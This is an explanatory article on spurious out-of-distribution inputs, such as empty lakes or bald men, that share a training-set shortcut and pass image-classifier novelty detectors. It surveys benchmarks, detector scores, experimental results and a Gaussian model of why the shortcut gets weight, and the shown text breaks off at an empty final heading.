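# Out-of-distribution inputs that share a training-set shortcut and pass novelty detectors

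## What is a spurious out-of-distribution input, and how does a novelty detector score it?

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the picture belongs to none of them. A classifier trained only on waterbirds and landbirds will label a photograph of a tractor as one or the other. Engineers therefore often pair the classifier with a novelty detector, which scores how familiar an input looks and flags it if the score falls below a threshold. Researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the known classes and is of the kind the classifier saw in training. An input that belongs to none of those classes is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the detector should flag it.

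A spurious out-of-distribution (OOD) input has none of the features that define a known class, but it does have an incidental feature, such as a background, that correlated with a label in the training images. Novelty detectors often fail to flag these inputs.

The usual illustration is a dataset of composite bird photographs called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs and pasted each one onto a scene from a second collection, Places: an ocean or a natural lake for water, a bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The species fixes the label. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and the other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and everything else counts as a landbird. (A few species landed in the wrong pile: *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust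 Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) corrects three landbirds, the Western Wood-Pewee, Eastern Towhee and Western Meadowlark, that had carried the waterbird label.)

In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Guessing from the scene alone would classify 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly. The scene is a shortcut feature because it correlates with the label in training but doesn't determine whether a bird is a waterbird. Core features, such as beak shape, do determine the class. Shortcut features are also called spurious, environmental or nuisance features, and core features are also called invariant or semantic features. The images with the usual scene for their class form the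 majority groups, and the other 240 form the minority groups.

The trained classifier might then receive a picture of an empty lake or of a boat on a lake. Neither picture contains a bird, but the water matches the water behind the waterbirds in a thousand training images.

### Familiar scene, unfamiliar content

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turned this example into a definition. They model an image as

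$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e),$$

where $z_{\text{inv}}$ stands for the core features, which depend on the label, $z_e$ for the features of the environment, and $\tau$ for whatever process turns the two into pixels. A spurious OOD input keeps an environment from the training data but takes its content from a label outside the known classes. A conventional OOD input has both an unknown label and an unknown environment, like a cat indoors. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, draw the same line under another name, "shared-nuisance OOD", for an input with an unseen label and a nuisance value that did occur in training.

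Crossing the two properties gives four cases.

| | Scene from the training data | Scene absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Known class of bird | ID input, including a waterbird on land | A waterbird indoors |
| No known class of bird | Spurious OOD input: a boat on a lake, an empty lake | Conventional OOD input: a cat indoors |

The waterbird on land is the case most easily confused with a spurious OOD input, since both break the pattern of the training set. But it is a waterbird, and the training set contains 56 others like it, so a system should accept it and label it correctly. A system that relies on the scene calls the waterbird on land a landbird and the empty lake a waterbird. The waterbird indoors has the core features, and only its setting is strange. Ming and colleagues leave such inputs to the separate field of OOD generalisation, which aims to classify them correctly rather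 than flag them.

The definition covers both the boat and the empty lake, but they pose slightly different problems. A boat adds something new to the picture, so a detector sensitive to unfamiliar shapes might catch it. An empty lake contains only things that also appear in the training images, and differs from them in lacking a bird. Ming and colleagues motivate their paper with the boat but run their Waterbirds tests on scenes of land and water from Places. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* does the same, and its notation represents the missing core features with an empty set. These tests therefore measure the miss rate for empty scenes, which may not carry over to boats.

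### Score, threshold and error rates

A novelty detector computes a familiarity score $S(x)$ and accepts the input when $S(x) \geq \lambda$. Practitioners usually choose the threshold $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) stress in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that this step needs no OOD data, which is convenient because nobody has a sample of everything that might turn up. Without OOD data, however, the procedure controls only the rate of false flags on ID inputs, which stays at about 5% as long as new ID inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. The rate at which the detector accepts OOD inputs depends on which ones it receives.

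Suppose a detector scores twenty ID bird images. The lowest five scores are 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.86, another ten are between 0.90 and 0.96, and the other five are above 0.97. A threshold of 0.66 accepts nineteen of the twenty images, or 95%, and wrongly flags only the image at 0.58. If five OOD images score 0.31, 0.52, 0.70, 0.88 and 0.97, the detector accepts the three that reach the threshold. The share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts at this setting is its FPR95, here 60%, and lower is better. FPR95 is short for "false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%". "Positive" means "accepted as familiar", so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector fails to flag.

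The second common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Twenty ID and five OOD images make 100 pairs. The OOD images at 0.31 and 0.52 score below all twenty ID images, the one at 0.70 below eighteen, the one at 0.88 below fifteen and the one at 0.97 below five. In total, 78 of the 100 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 78%. Someone who saw only that figure might think the detector passable, even though it misses three of the five OOD images at its working threshold.

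In Waterbirds, the minority groups (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water) make up 240 of the 4,795 training images, or 5%. If ID inputs came in the training proportions, a detector could flag nearly all the minority images and still accept 95% of ID inputs. But Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two scenes in the test set, so half of the ID test images show an unusual pairing, and a threshold fitted to those images has to accept most of the unusual pairings. The choice of ID images can therefore change FPR95 even if the detector stays the same.

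### Four scores

The classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The logit of class $k$ for input $x$ is written $f_k(x)$. Output-based scores use only the logits.

The oldest of the four is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

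$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. The score is the largest of these numbers, which is the classifier's confidence in its prediction. With two classes, the score depends only on the size of the gap between the logits, and a gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the raw probability, taken in isolation, is a misleading proxy for confidence, but a detector only needs OOD inputs to score lower than ID inputs.

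Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the confidence with an energy,

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T},$$

in which $T$ is a temperature that a practitioner can tune. Higher energy means a less familiar input, so the familiarity score is $-E(x)$. At $T = 1$, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes, the energy is the negative logarithm of the denominator in the softmax formula. It follows that

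$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) + E(x),$$

and this identity contains the whole difference between the two scores. Softmax confidence cancels the overall level of the logits and the energy keeps it. Take logits of 10 and 2 for one image and 5 and −3 for another. The gap is 8 both times and the confidence is identical, at 0.9997, but the negative energies are about 10 and 5. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this sort, in which an ID image and a house-number photograph get confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 and negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The energy score helps, then, when OOD inputs produce weaker logits all round. It has nothing extra to offer when an OOD input produces logits as strong as those of a real waterbird.

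Feature-based scores skip the outputs and work on the feature vector $\varphi(x)$, the list of numbers that the encoder (the part of the network that turns an input into features) computes for the image. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise the training features of each class $k$ by their mean $\mu_k$, estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, and score a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest mean:

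$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_k \; -(\varphi(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\varphi(x)-\mu_k).$$

This is an ordinary squared distance, but with more weight given to directions in which members of a class vary little. A displacement of 3 adds 9 to the total along an axis with variance 1, but only 1 along an axis with variance 9.

The "Mahalanobis" detector varies between papers. Lee and colleagues add a small perturbation to the input, compute the score at every layer of the network, and combine the scores using fitted weights. Zhang and Ranganath use only the last layer before the output. They point out that Ming and colleagues combine features from all layers, which requires a validation set of OOD examples. Tuning on such examples gives a detector an advantage over the single-layer version.

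Sun and colleagues dropped the class means altogether. They scale every feature vector to length one, $u(x) = \varphi(x)/\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert$, sort the training images by their distance from the new input, and take the distance to the $k$-th nearest:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert u(x) - u_{(k)} \rVert.$$

A high score means that at least $k$ training images lie close by. They made the change because the Mahalanobis score treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, and the features of their own networks failed a statistical test of normality. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about shape and doesn't use the class labels. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes setting its threshold by computing the $k$-th neighbour distance for each of the $n$ reference images, sorting the distances in ascending order and cutting at position $n(1-\alpha)$,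 where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of false flags. With the Waterbirds training set and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut falls at the 4,555th distance.

The choice of $k$ matters for small groups. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, and 200 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so at $k = 200$ the neighbour that sets the score of a new image from this group must come from another group.

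Both feature-based scores assume that OOD inputs lie relatively far from the training data in feature space. Nothing in how the scores are constructed guarantees this for an image of an empty lake.

### The three test beds

Ming and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds for detection experiments so that they could vary the correlation strength $r$, the share of each class that appears on its usual scene. They set $r$ to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. At 0.5, the scene carries no information about the bird. The spurious OOD inputs are scenes with no bird, and the conventional ones come from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and from LSUN and iSUN, two collections of scene photographs. Each new value of $r$ requires new composites, so research groups generate their own copies of Waterbirds, and Zhang and Ranganath warn that results are sensitive to the random seed used to generate each copy.

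In CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits with attribute tags, the shortcut is gender rather than background. Ming and colleagues train a classifier to tell grey hair from non-grey hair, on data in which 82.9% of the grey-haired people are men and 82.9% of the others are women. Bald men are the spurious OOD inputs, since they have the shortcut feature (male) but no hair to classify. Zhang and Ranganath instead use Sagawa and colleagues' task, blond against not blond, with bald people as the OOD inputs. A male face is evidence for grey hair in the first version and against blond hair in the second, so the two CelebA figures are not comparable even when the same novelty score is used. Bald men are also less clearly OOD than the empty lake, because they do not have grey hair and fall outside "non-grey" only if that class means "has hair of some other colour".

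The coloured digits are a modified version of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Ming and colleagues keep the digits 0 and 1 as known classes and give them coloured backgrounds, mostly red or purple for 0 and green or pink for 1. The spurious OOD inputs are other digits on the same colours. Zhang and Ranganath's version has two colours, red and green, and uses blue digits as conventional OOD inputs. In their version, the digit itself only partly predicts the class. In the four-colour version, each class has two usual colours and $r$ is the probability of each one, so values of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 correspond to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on Waterbirds.

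## How often do such inputs pass as familiar?

Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on each of their three versions of Waterbirds. They started from pretrained weights, trained for 30 epochs and repeated every setting four times. They scored every image by its energy.

| FPR95 in % (± standard deviation over four runs) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
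| Empty land and water scenes (spurious) | 59.9 ± 12.4 | 74.2 ± 13.1 | 74.4 ± 12.5 |
| iSUN scenes (conventional) | 19.7 ± 10.7 | 43.2 ± 12.5 | 57.4 ± 15.5 |
| LSUN scenes (conventional) | 22.6 ± 12.1 | 43.3 ± 16.7 | 52.7 ± 13.7 |
| SVHN house numbers (conventional) | 15.3 ± 5.1 | 25.5 ± 8.1 | 43.9 ± 23.8 |
| Classification accuracy on birds | 96.9 | 96.6 | 94.7 |

For comparison, a detector that scored inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%. At r = 0.7, the trained detector accepts about 75% of empty scenes, but an average of only 37% of inputs from the three conventional sets.

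### How much of this comes from the correlation?

At r = 0.5, the scene carries no information about the label, yet 60% of the empty scenes still pass, compared with 19% of the conventional images. A familiar setting therefore seems to be enough to make an image look familiar. The correlation at r = 0.7 adds another 14 points to the pass rate for empty scenes, so most of the misses at that level would occur without it.

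The correlation also makes detection much worse where no scene is shared. Between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the average for the conventional sets climbs from 19% to 51%, more than twice the rise for the empty scenes, and the gap between spurious and conventional inputs shrinks from 41 points to 23. So the figures support the claims that shared scenes are hard to flag and that a correlated training set makes a worse detector in general, but not the claim that the correlation hurts mainly on shared scenes.

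Even the 14-point difference between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7 is uncertain. With a standard deviation of about 12 over four runs, each average has a standard error of about 6 points, so the difference is only about 1.6 times its own standard error. The drop in AUROC, from 88.5% to 81.0%, is somewhat clearer. Between r = 0.7 and r = 0.9, the FPR95 changes by 0.2 points and the AUROC by 1.2, but this much noise could easily mask a real change of ten points, so one can't conclude that the effect has levelled off.

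The coloured digits, where Ming and colleagues trained the network from scratch, provide better evidence for a dose-response. The detector accepted 5.4% of the unknown digits on familiar colours when the colours were uninformative, 13.5% in the second setting and 30.5% in the third. The standard deviations are below 2 points for the first two figures and about 10 for the last, so at least the first increase is much larger than the noise. The detector accepted under 1% of conventional images in the first two settings and 6 to 10% in the third. Accuracy on the known digits was at least 99.97% throughout, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed these increases.

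In the uncorrelated case, 5% of spurious inputs pass for the digits and 60% for the birds. One likely reason for the gap is that an unknown digit on a familiar colour adds a new shape to the image, whereas the Waterbirds scenes only leave out the bird. But a flat coloured background is also far simpler than a forest, and two digits are easier to learn than two hundred species of bird, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

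### Bald men, and the labels the classifier gives

Of the three tests, CelebA had the least variation between runs. With grey and non-grey hair as the two known classes and r at about 0.8, the detector accepted 71.3% of the images of bald men, with a standard deviation of 4 points. It accepted 17.4% of iSUN images, 18.9% of LSUN images and 5.6% of SVHN images. Variation between runs doesn't explain a gap of more than 50 points.

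This could partly be because the conventional sets contain no faces. Besides gender, a photo of a bald man shares much else with the training images, including a face, the framing of a celebrity portrait, and similar skin and clothing. Ming and colleagues also trained on a version with the correlation reduced to 0.7, and the detector accepted 70.2% of the bald men. That is about one point lower than with the stronger correlation, well within the noise, and is consistent with shared context mattering apart from correlation. They didn't reduce the correlation further because the groups would have become too small for stable training.

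Ming and colleagues checked whether the shortcut is responsible by looking at the class the network assigned to each spurious input. The network labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds, 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds and 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired.

The water figure is the strongest evidence, because fewer than a quarter of the birds in the original Waterbirds training set are waterbirds. A network that defaulted to the more common class when it found no bird would have answered "landbird". The land figure is weaker evidence, since this default would produce the same answer. Age could also explain the result for bald men, since baldness and grey hair both become more common with age. A network that had learned to estimate age from a face would also call most bald men grey-haired, and the experiment doesn't separate age from gender.

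A matching label doesn't by itself mean that the detector failed. The classifier could choose "waterbird" with a score low enough to get the scene flagged. The label shows which way the shortcut pulls the output, and FPR95 measures how often the score is high enough to pass. (That confidence can be arbitrarily high on such an input is a theorem, which Ming and colleagues prove for a simple model.)

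### Five scores on the same task

Ming and colleagues then compared five scores at high correlation (r = 0.7 for Waterbirds, about 0.8 for CelebA and the strongest setting for the digits). Two of them, ODIN and the Gram score, are new to this report. ODIN is a softmax confidence computed after dividing the logits by a temperature and shifting the input slightly in the direction that changes the confidence most. The Gram score measures whether products of pairs of feature channels within the network's layers are unusual for the training data. Each table cell gives the FPR95 for spurious inputs, then for conventional ones.

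| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.7 / 47.5 | 83.7 / 22.6 | 43.0 / 3.2 |
| ODIN | 77.3 / 34.1 | 81.1 / 11.5 | 38.1 / 1.9 |
| Energy | 74.2 / 37.4 | 71.3 / 13.9 | 30.5 / 7.7 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 69.4 / 0.8 | 78.8 / 2.3 | 15.0 / 0.04 |
| Gram | 58.3 / 0.7 | 81.2 / 3.1 | 4.3 / 0.05 |

On Waterbirds, switching from softmax confidence to the Mahalanobis score nearly eliminates misses on conventional test images, such as house numbers and rooms. But it lowers the miss rate on empty lakes and forests by only five points, and the detector still accepts two out of three of them. Conventional tests therefore don't show how well a detector will reject inputs that share a training-set shortcut.

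No single score is best on every dataset. Ming and colleagues single out the Mahalanobis score as the most helpful for spurious inputs, but in their own results the Gram score has the lowest miss rate (FPR95) on Waterbirds and the digits. On CelebA's images of bald men, the energy score has the lowest miss rate and the Gram score has one of the highest. Later papers disagree on whether feature-based scores have any reliable advantage.

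### Repeating the experiment

Zhang and Ranganath repeated the comparison with softmax confidence and their single-layer Mahalanobis score. They used a ResNet-18 for Waterbirds and CelebA and a four-layer network for the digits, and averaged over five random seeds. They kept the training set the same size as they varied r, because a larger r could otherwise come with less data.

Their results point in the same direction as the original ones. Detection was generally worse for inputs that shared a nuisance feature with the training data. With softmax confidence, it got worse as the correlation grew, and in some settings AUROC was 50% or lower. The Mahalanobis score performed poorly but varied less with correlation strength, and on Waterbirds it could do worse than the output-based scores even when the correlation was strong.

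The most direct comparison is the energy score on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, for which both studies used four seeds. Ming and colleagues reported an AUROC of 81.0% with a standard error of 2.2, and Zhang and Ranganath reported 82.1% with a standard error of 1.6. The difference is smaller than either standard error. Zhang and Ranganath's absolute numbers differ from Ming and colleagues' elsewhere, which they attribute to differences in the hair-colour task, the layers and the seed used to generate Waterbirds.

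The seed, which usually gets too little attention, can give two laboratories different training pictures even when they use the same recipe and the same r. If a laboratory generates one copy of the dataset and trains on it repeatedly, its error bars capture the variation between training runs but not between copies. The error bars therefore understate the uncertainty, and a difference of a few points between detectors in two papers means very little.

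Zhang and Ranganath also argue that these inputs are not rare, because anomalies in deployment tend to appear in the same settings as normal inputs. A manufacturer, for example, wants to catch defective products on its own factory floor and has little use for a detector that flags working products in a new setting. This argument is based on where detectors are used, not on a measured frequency, but if it is right, conventional test sets mostly sample the less relevant kind of failure.

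A larger replication, by Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, covered eleven existing detectors and used a pretrained ResNet-50 as the encoder. They ran each experiment with five seeds, at the highest correlation available for each dataset. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA they used UrbanCars, in which two shortcuts go with the type of car: the background and an object that appears near the car. The OOD images there show the background alone or the background with the object, but no car. Here are the FPR95 values for the four scores that recur most often in this literature:

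| Score | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87.9 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| Energy | 89.2 | 95.5 | 98.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.2 | 39.0 | 96.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.8 | 42.5 | 94.4 |

The output-based scores fail even more often here than in 2021. On UrbanCars, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 38.5%, well below chance, so the classifier is usually more confident about a street without a car than about a car. This can happen because the ID images include cars on the wrong background, where the two cues conflict and lower the confidence, while an empty street has no conflicting cues.

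The nearest-neighbour score is the big exception. With an encoder of ordinary pretrained features, it misses about one empty Waterbirds scene in twenty, so spurious inputs don't always defeat novelty detectors. On CelebA, however, all eleven detectors accept more than 94% of the bald men. The test may partly explain this result, because CelebA has noisy labels, as Zohrabi and colleagues note, and bald men are not clearly OOD.

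### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

All of these tests have two known classes, and in most of them a researcher chose the shortcut in advance. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for shortcuts that nobody had planted. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and most image classifiers train on it. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough, without the class object, to make a classifier predict the class.

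Their search begins with the logit. In the last layer, the logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum of the features $\varphi(x)$ plus a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues keep the terms of this sum separate, in a vector $\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \varphi(x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. They collect these vectors for all training images of the class and run a principal component analysis, which finds the directions $v_l$ along which the images differ most. The logit then splits into one contribution per direction:

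$$f_k(x) = \text{const} + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x), \qquad \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = s_l\, c_l(x).$$

Here $c_l(x)$ is how far the image's vector lies from the class average along $v_l$, and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$, which converts that distance into a change in the logit. One of these directions tends to correspond to a subgroup of the training images, such as hummingbirds photographed at a feeder. An image with a large $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ gets much of its "hummingbird" logit from what the images in that subgroup have in common.

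For each direction, the method starts from a plain grey image and changes it to make the contribution as large as possible. This requires an adversarially robust network, one trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise. If the result looks like a bird feeder and the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feature is suspect. A person then inspects the ten most suspicious directions per class, along with the training images that activate them most. The inspection took about 45 seconds per class, or some 13 hours in total, and yielded 337 candidates. After a second person checked these, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

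Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. For each of 100 features, they ranked the nine million pictures in OpenImages by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ and selected 75 in which two people agreed that the feature was present and the class absent. They named the resulting 7,500 pictures Spurious ImageNet. Classifiers label bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. In two of the examples, a bee sits on the feeder, and the classifiers still predict "hummingbird" although "bee" is one of the thousand classes.

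About 15% of the hummingbird training images show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. By the measure used for Waterbirds, the correlation strength (r) is 0.15 to 0.3, far below the values Ming and colleagues tested. But hummingbird feeders appear in no other class of the training set, so a feeder is an excellent clue when it is present. A low r therefore doesn't protect against the shortcut if the feature rarely appears in other classes.

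Neuhaus and colleagues measure how much classifiers rely on spurious features by computing an area under the curve for each class. For hummingbirds, this is the probability that a classifier assigns "hummingbird" a higher probability on a picture of a hummingbird than on a picture that has only the spurious feature. A classifier that didn't rely on the feature should score 1. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet, averaged 0.803 over the 100 classes, so in about a fifth of such pairs it gave the higher probability to the picture without the object. The same architecture reached 0.910 when pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, in which some of the shortcuts, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, are classes of their own. Classifiers built on CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, scored similarly to this pretrained version, at 0.879 and 0.912.

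These numbers come from a dataset that includes an image only if at least two of four chosen classifiers predicted the wrong class. The dataset therefore shows that the failure exists across many classes, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all feeder photographs would cause it. A stricter search, which required all four classifiers to agree, gives a rough idea. In the reported examples, between 77 (hummingbird) and 179 (freight car) of the top 625 images retrieved per feature qualified. These counts still don't give an error rate, because some of the rejected images did contain the object.

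The evidence that the feature causes the prediction is stronger. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the positive contributions of the flagged directions from the logits and changed nothing else. The robust network's average rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and its accuracy fell by 0.6 points. This measure uses one class's probability rather than a detector's threshold, but each of the eleven novelty detectors that Zohrabi and colleagues tried accepted more than half of the same photographs.

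### New objects in familiar pictures

Empty lakes, empty streets and unoccupied bird feeders all lack the object that the class requires. The boat on the lake needs a different test because it adds an object. Zohrabi and colleagues built such a test from photographs of 26 kinds of animal on eight types of background. They used 24 kinds for training and held out the other two as OOD. The held-out animals appear in much the same settings as the known ones.

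On these images, the nearest-neighbour score accepts 79.9% of the unknown animals and softmax confidence accepts 83.8%, so nearest neighbours have lost almost all the advantage they had on empty scenes. Part of the difficulty must come from the animals themselves, since unknown ones share fur, legs and eyes with the known ones, and the standard deviations of 11 and 6.5 points are large. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the 4.8% on Waterbirds would hold for boats.

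Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, asked a related question on a larger scale, which was whether detectors respond to new kinds of object or to pictures that merely look different. Test sets usually mix the two, because researchers collect the unknown objects from another source with its own style. Yang and colleagues took their unknown objects from ImageNet-21k, which was collected by the same procedure as the thousand training classes. They removed every class that was a broader or narrower version of a known one, and all living things, whose categories overlap confusingly. They spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another 6 reviewing the images, which left 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

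Nine detectors were tested on 13 convolutional networks, using unknown objects in familiar-looking pictures. Softmax confidence, the oldest detector, separated known from unknown classes with an AUROC of 79.8%. The best newer score reached 80.7%, and the nearest-neighbour score was the worst of the nine, at 59.3%. The best newer score led softmax confidence by only 0.9 points, compared with 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, an OOD set from a different source.

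Yang and colleagues also compared photographs of unknown objects with sketches of known ones. A detector of new classes should score the sketches as more familiar, but all nine detectors scored the unknown objects as more familiar in more than half of the pairs. The nearest-neighbour score did so in about three out of four pairs (AUROC 26.3%). Softmax confidence came closest to chance, with an AUROC of 46.4%.

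In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier 98% confident in the right answer. The energy score ranked the picture above 99% of the photographs of unknown objects before the zoom, but above only 83.7% afterwards. Even untrained networks with random weights scored blurred pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. These networks have no known classes, so the differences can only come from the statistics of the pixels.

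Yang and colleagues tested changes of style (sketches, blur, noise and zoom) but did not vary backgrounds, so their results are only indirect evidence about the empty lake. Still, a score that responds mainly to an unusual look is poorly suited to flagging a new object in a picture that looks ordinary.

### Vision-language models

Most of the classifiers above learned their classes from labelled images. Vision-language models such as CLIP can instead compare an image with a written description of each class, without training on the dataset. Zohrabi and colleagues cite two detectors of this kind that reach AUROCs of 98.4% and 98.6% on Waterbirds. They call the comparison hardly fair, since a model that never trained on the correlated birds could not have learned the correlation from them. The test images are again scenes without a bird. *NegRefine* (2025), another detector that works from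 class names, also tests Waterbirds against backgrounds from Places.

The backgrounds do affect these models, however. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, with their weights frozen. Each model answered only when its confidence passed a threshold, set so that it would answer on about 80% of the bird images. They measured confidence by the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, which with two classes ranks images exactly as softmax confidence does. The models' answer rate on the group of birds they answered on least often was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate, and swapping the background behind the same bird changed the margin. Using the highest logit as the score instead reduced the shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised the share of wrong answers among the accepted images by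 about 2 points.

All of those images contain a bird, so the experiment measures how many bird images the detector rejects, not how many empty scenes it accepts. The same limit applies to *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), which covers 194 models from 16 families. Larger models and more training data brought the expected gains on ImageNet, but performance followed that pattern less closely on CelebA, which has one shortcut, and the relation was negligible on UrbanCars, which has two (correlation 0.05). Labeling a car correctly against a misleading background is a different task from detecting novelty when only the background is present.

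## Why does confidence stay high when only the shortcut is present?

The simplest explanation, proposed by Zhang and Ranganath, is that the classifier's output depends on little besides the scene. If $f(x) \approx g(z)$, where $f$ is the classifier, $z$ is the shortcut feature and $g$ is some function, then an empty lake and a duck on a lake produce nearly the same logits, and no score computed from the logits can separate them. This also explains why conventional OOD images are easier to flag. A house number, for example, has a $z$ that never occurred in training, so its output can differ from the output for birds.

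Even a well-calibrated classifier can be highly confident that a picture of an empty lake shows a waterbird. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,241 images have a water background, and 1,057 of them show waterbirds. A classifier that used only the scene and gave accurate probabilities would give every picture of water an 85% probability of "waterbird". That is the right probability if the picture contains one of the two kinds of bird, but an empty lake contains neither.

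Real classifiers also use the bird, at least a little. Ming and colleagues prove that, in their model, a classifier that uses both cues can still reach any level of confidence on an input that has only the shortcut.

### How the shortcut gets its weight

The model has two classes, $y = 1$ (say, waterbird) and $y = -1$ (landbird), and $\eta$ is the probability of $y = 1$. Core and environment features both follow Gaussian distributions:

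$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\ \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

Changing the class flips the sign of both averages. The core parameters are the same across environments, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ vary. In this derivation, an environment is best pictured as a batch of data in which scenes correlate with labels, such as the photographs from one region, rather than a single scene such as water.

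Suppose the classifier works with a feature vector $\varphi$ that is a linear combination of the two kinds of feature. Within each class, $\varphi$ is also Gaussian, with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the two classes are the log of the ratio of their densities plus the log of the ratio of their frequencies. The squared terms in the two densities cancel, which leaves

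$$\log \frac{P(y=1 \mid \varphi)}{P(y=-1 \mid \varphi)} = 2\,\varphi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The best classifier is therefore linear, and it gives an independent feature a weight of twice its mean divided by its variance. A background feature that separates the classes well gets a large weight, just as a beak would.

One might try to exclude the scene by looking for a classifier whose weights are optimal in every environment at once, because the background statistics vary and the bird's don't. Ming and colleagues show that this requirement can fail to remove the shortcut. They replace the environment features with a single number, $p^\top z_e$, where $p$ is a direction of length one. The optimal weight on this number in environment $e$ is $2p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, so it is the same in every environment if

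$$p^\top \mu_e = \beta\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every } e,$$

with one positive constant $\beta$. This gives one linear equation per environment. A solution always exists if the environments don't outnumber the environment features and their means are linearly independent.

For example, suppose two collections of photographs have two environment features, the amount of water and the brightness, each with variance 1. The average waterbird has the values (2, 1) in the first collection and (2, −1) in the second. Comparing the collections eliminates brightness because its relation to the label reverses. The direction $p = (1, 0)$, which measures only water, gives 2 in both collections, so $\beta = 2$ and the water cue remains.

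A third collection with the average (0, 1), where water doesn't predict the bird, would rule out the shortcut, but one with the average (2, 0) would not. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, under further conditions, a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment uses only core features if there are more environments than environment features. But photographs have many environment features, and Ming and colleagues point out that datasets with such diverse environments are expensive to collect.

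The shortcut also lowers the training error. Suppose one core feature has mean 1.5 and variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. The best classifier has an error rate of 6.7% with the core feature alone, 2.3% with the water alone and 0.6% with both. For equally common classes, Ming and colleagues' condition for the shortcut alone to give a lower risk than the core features alone is $\sigma_e\beta > \lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert/\sigma_{\text{inv}}$, which holds here because 2 > 1.5.

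### Removing the bird

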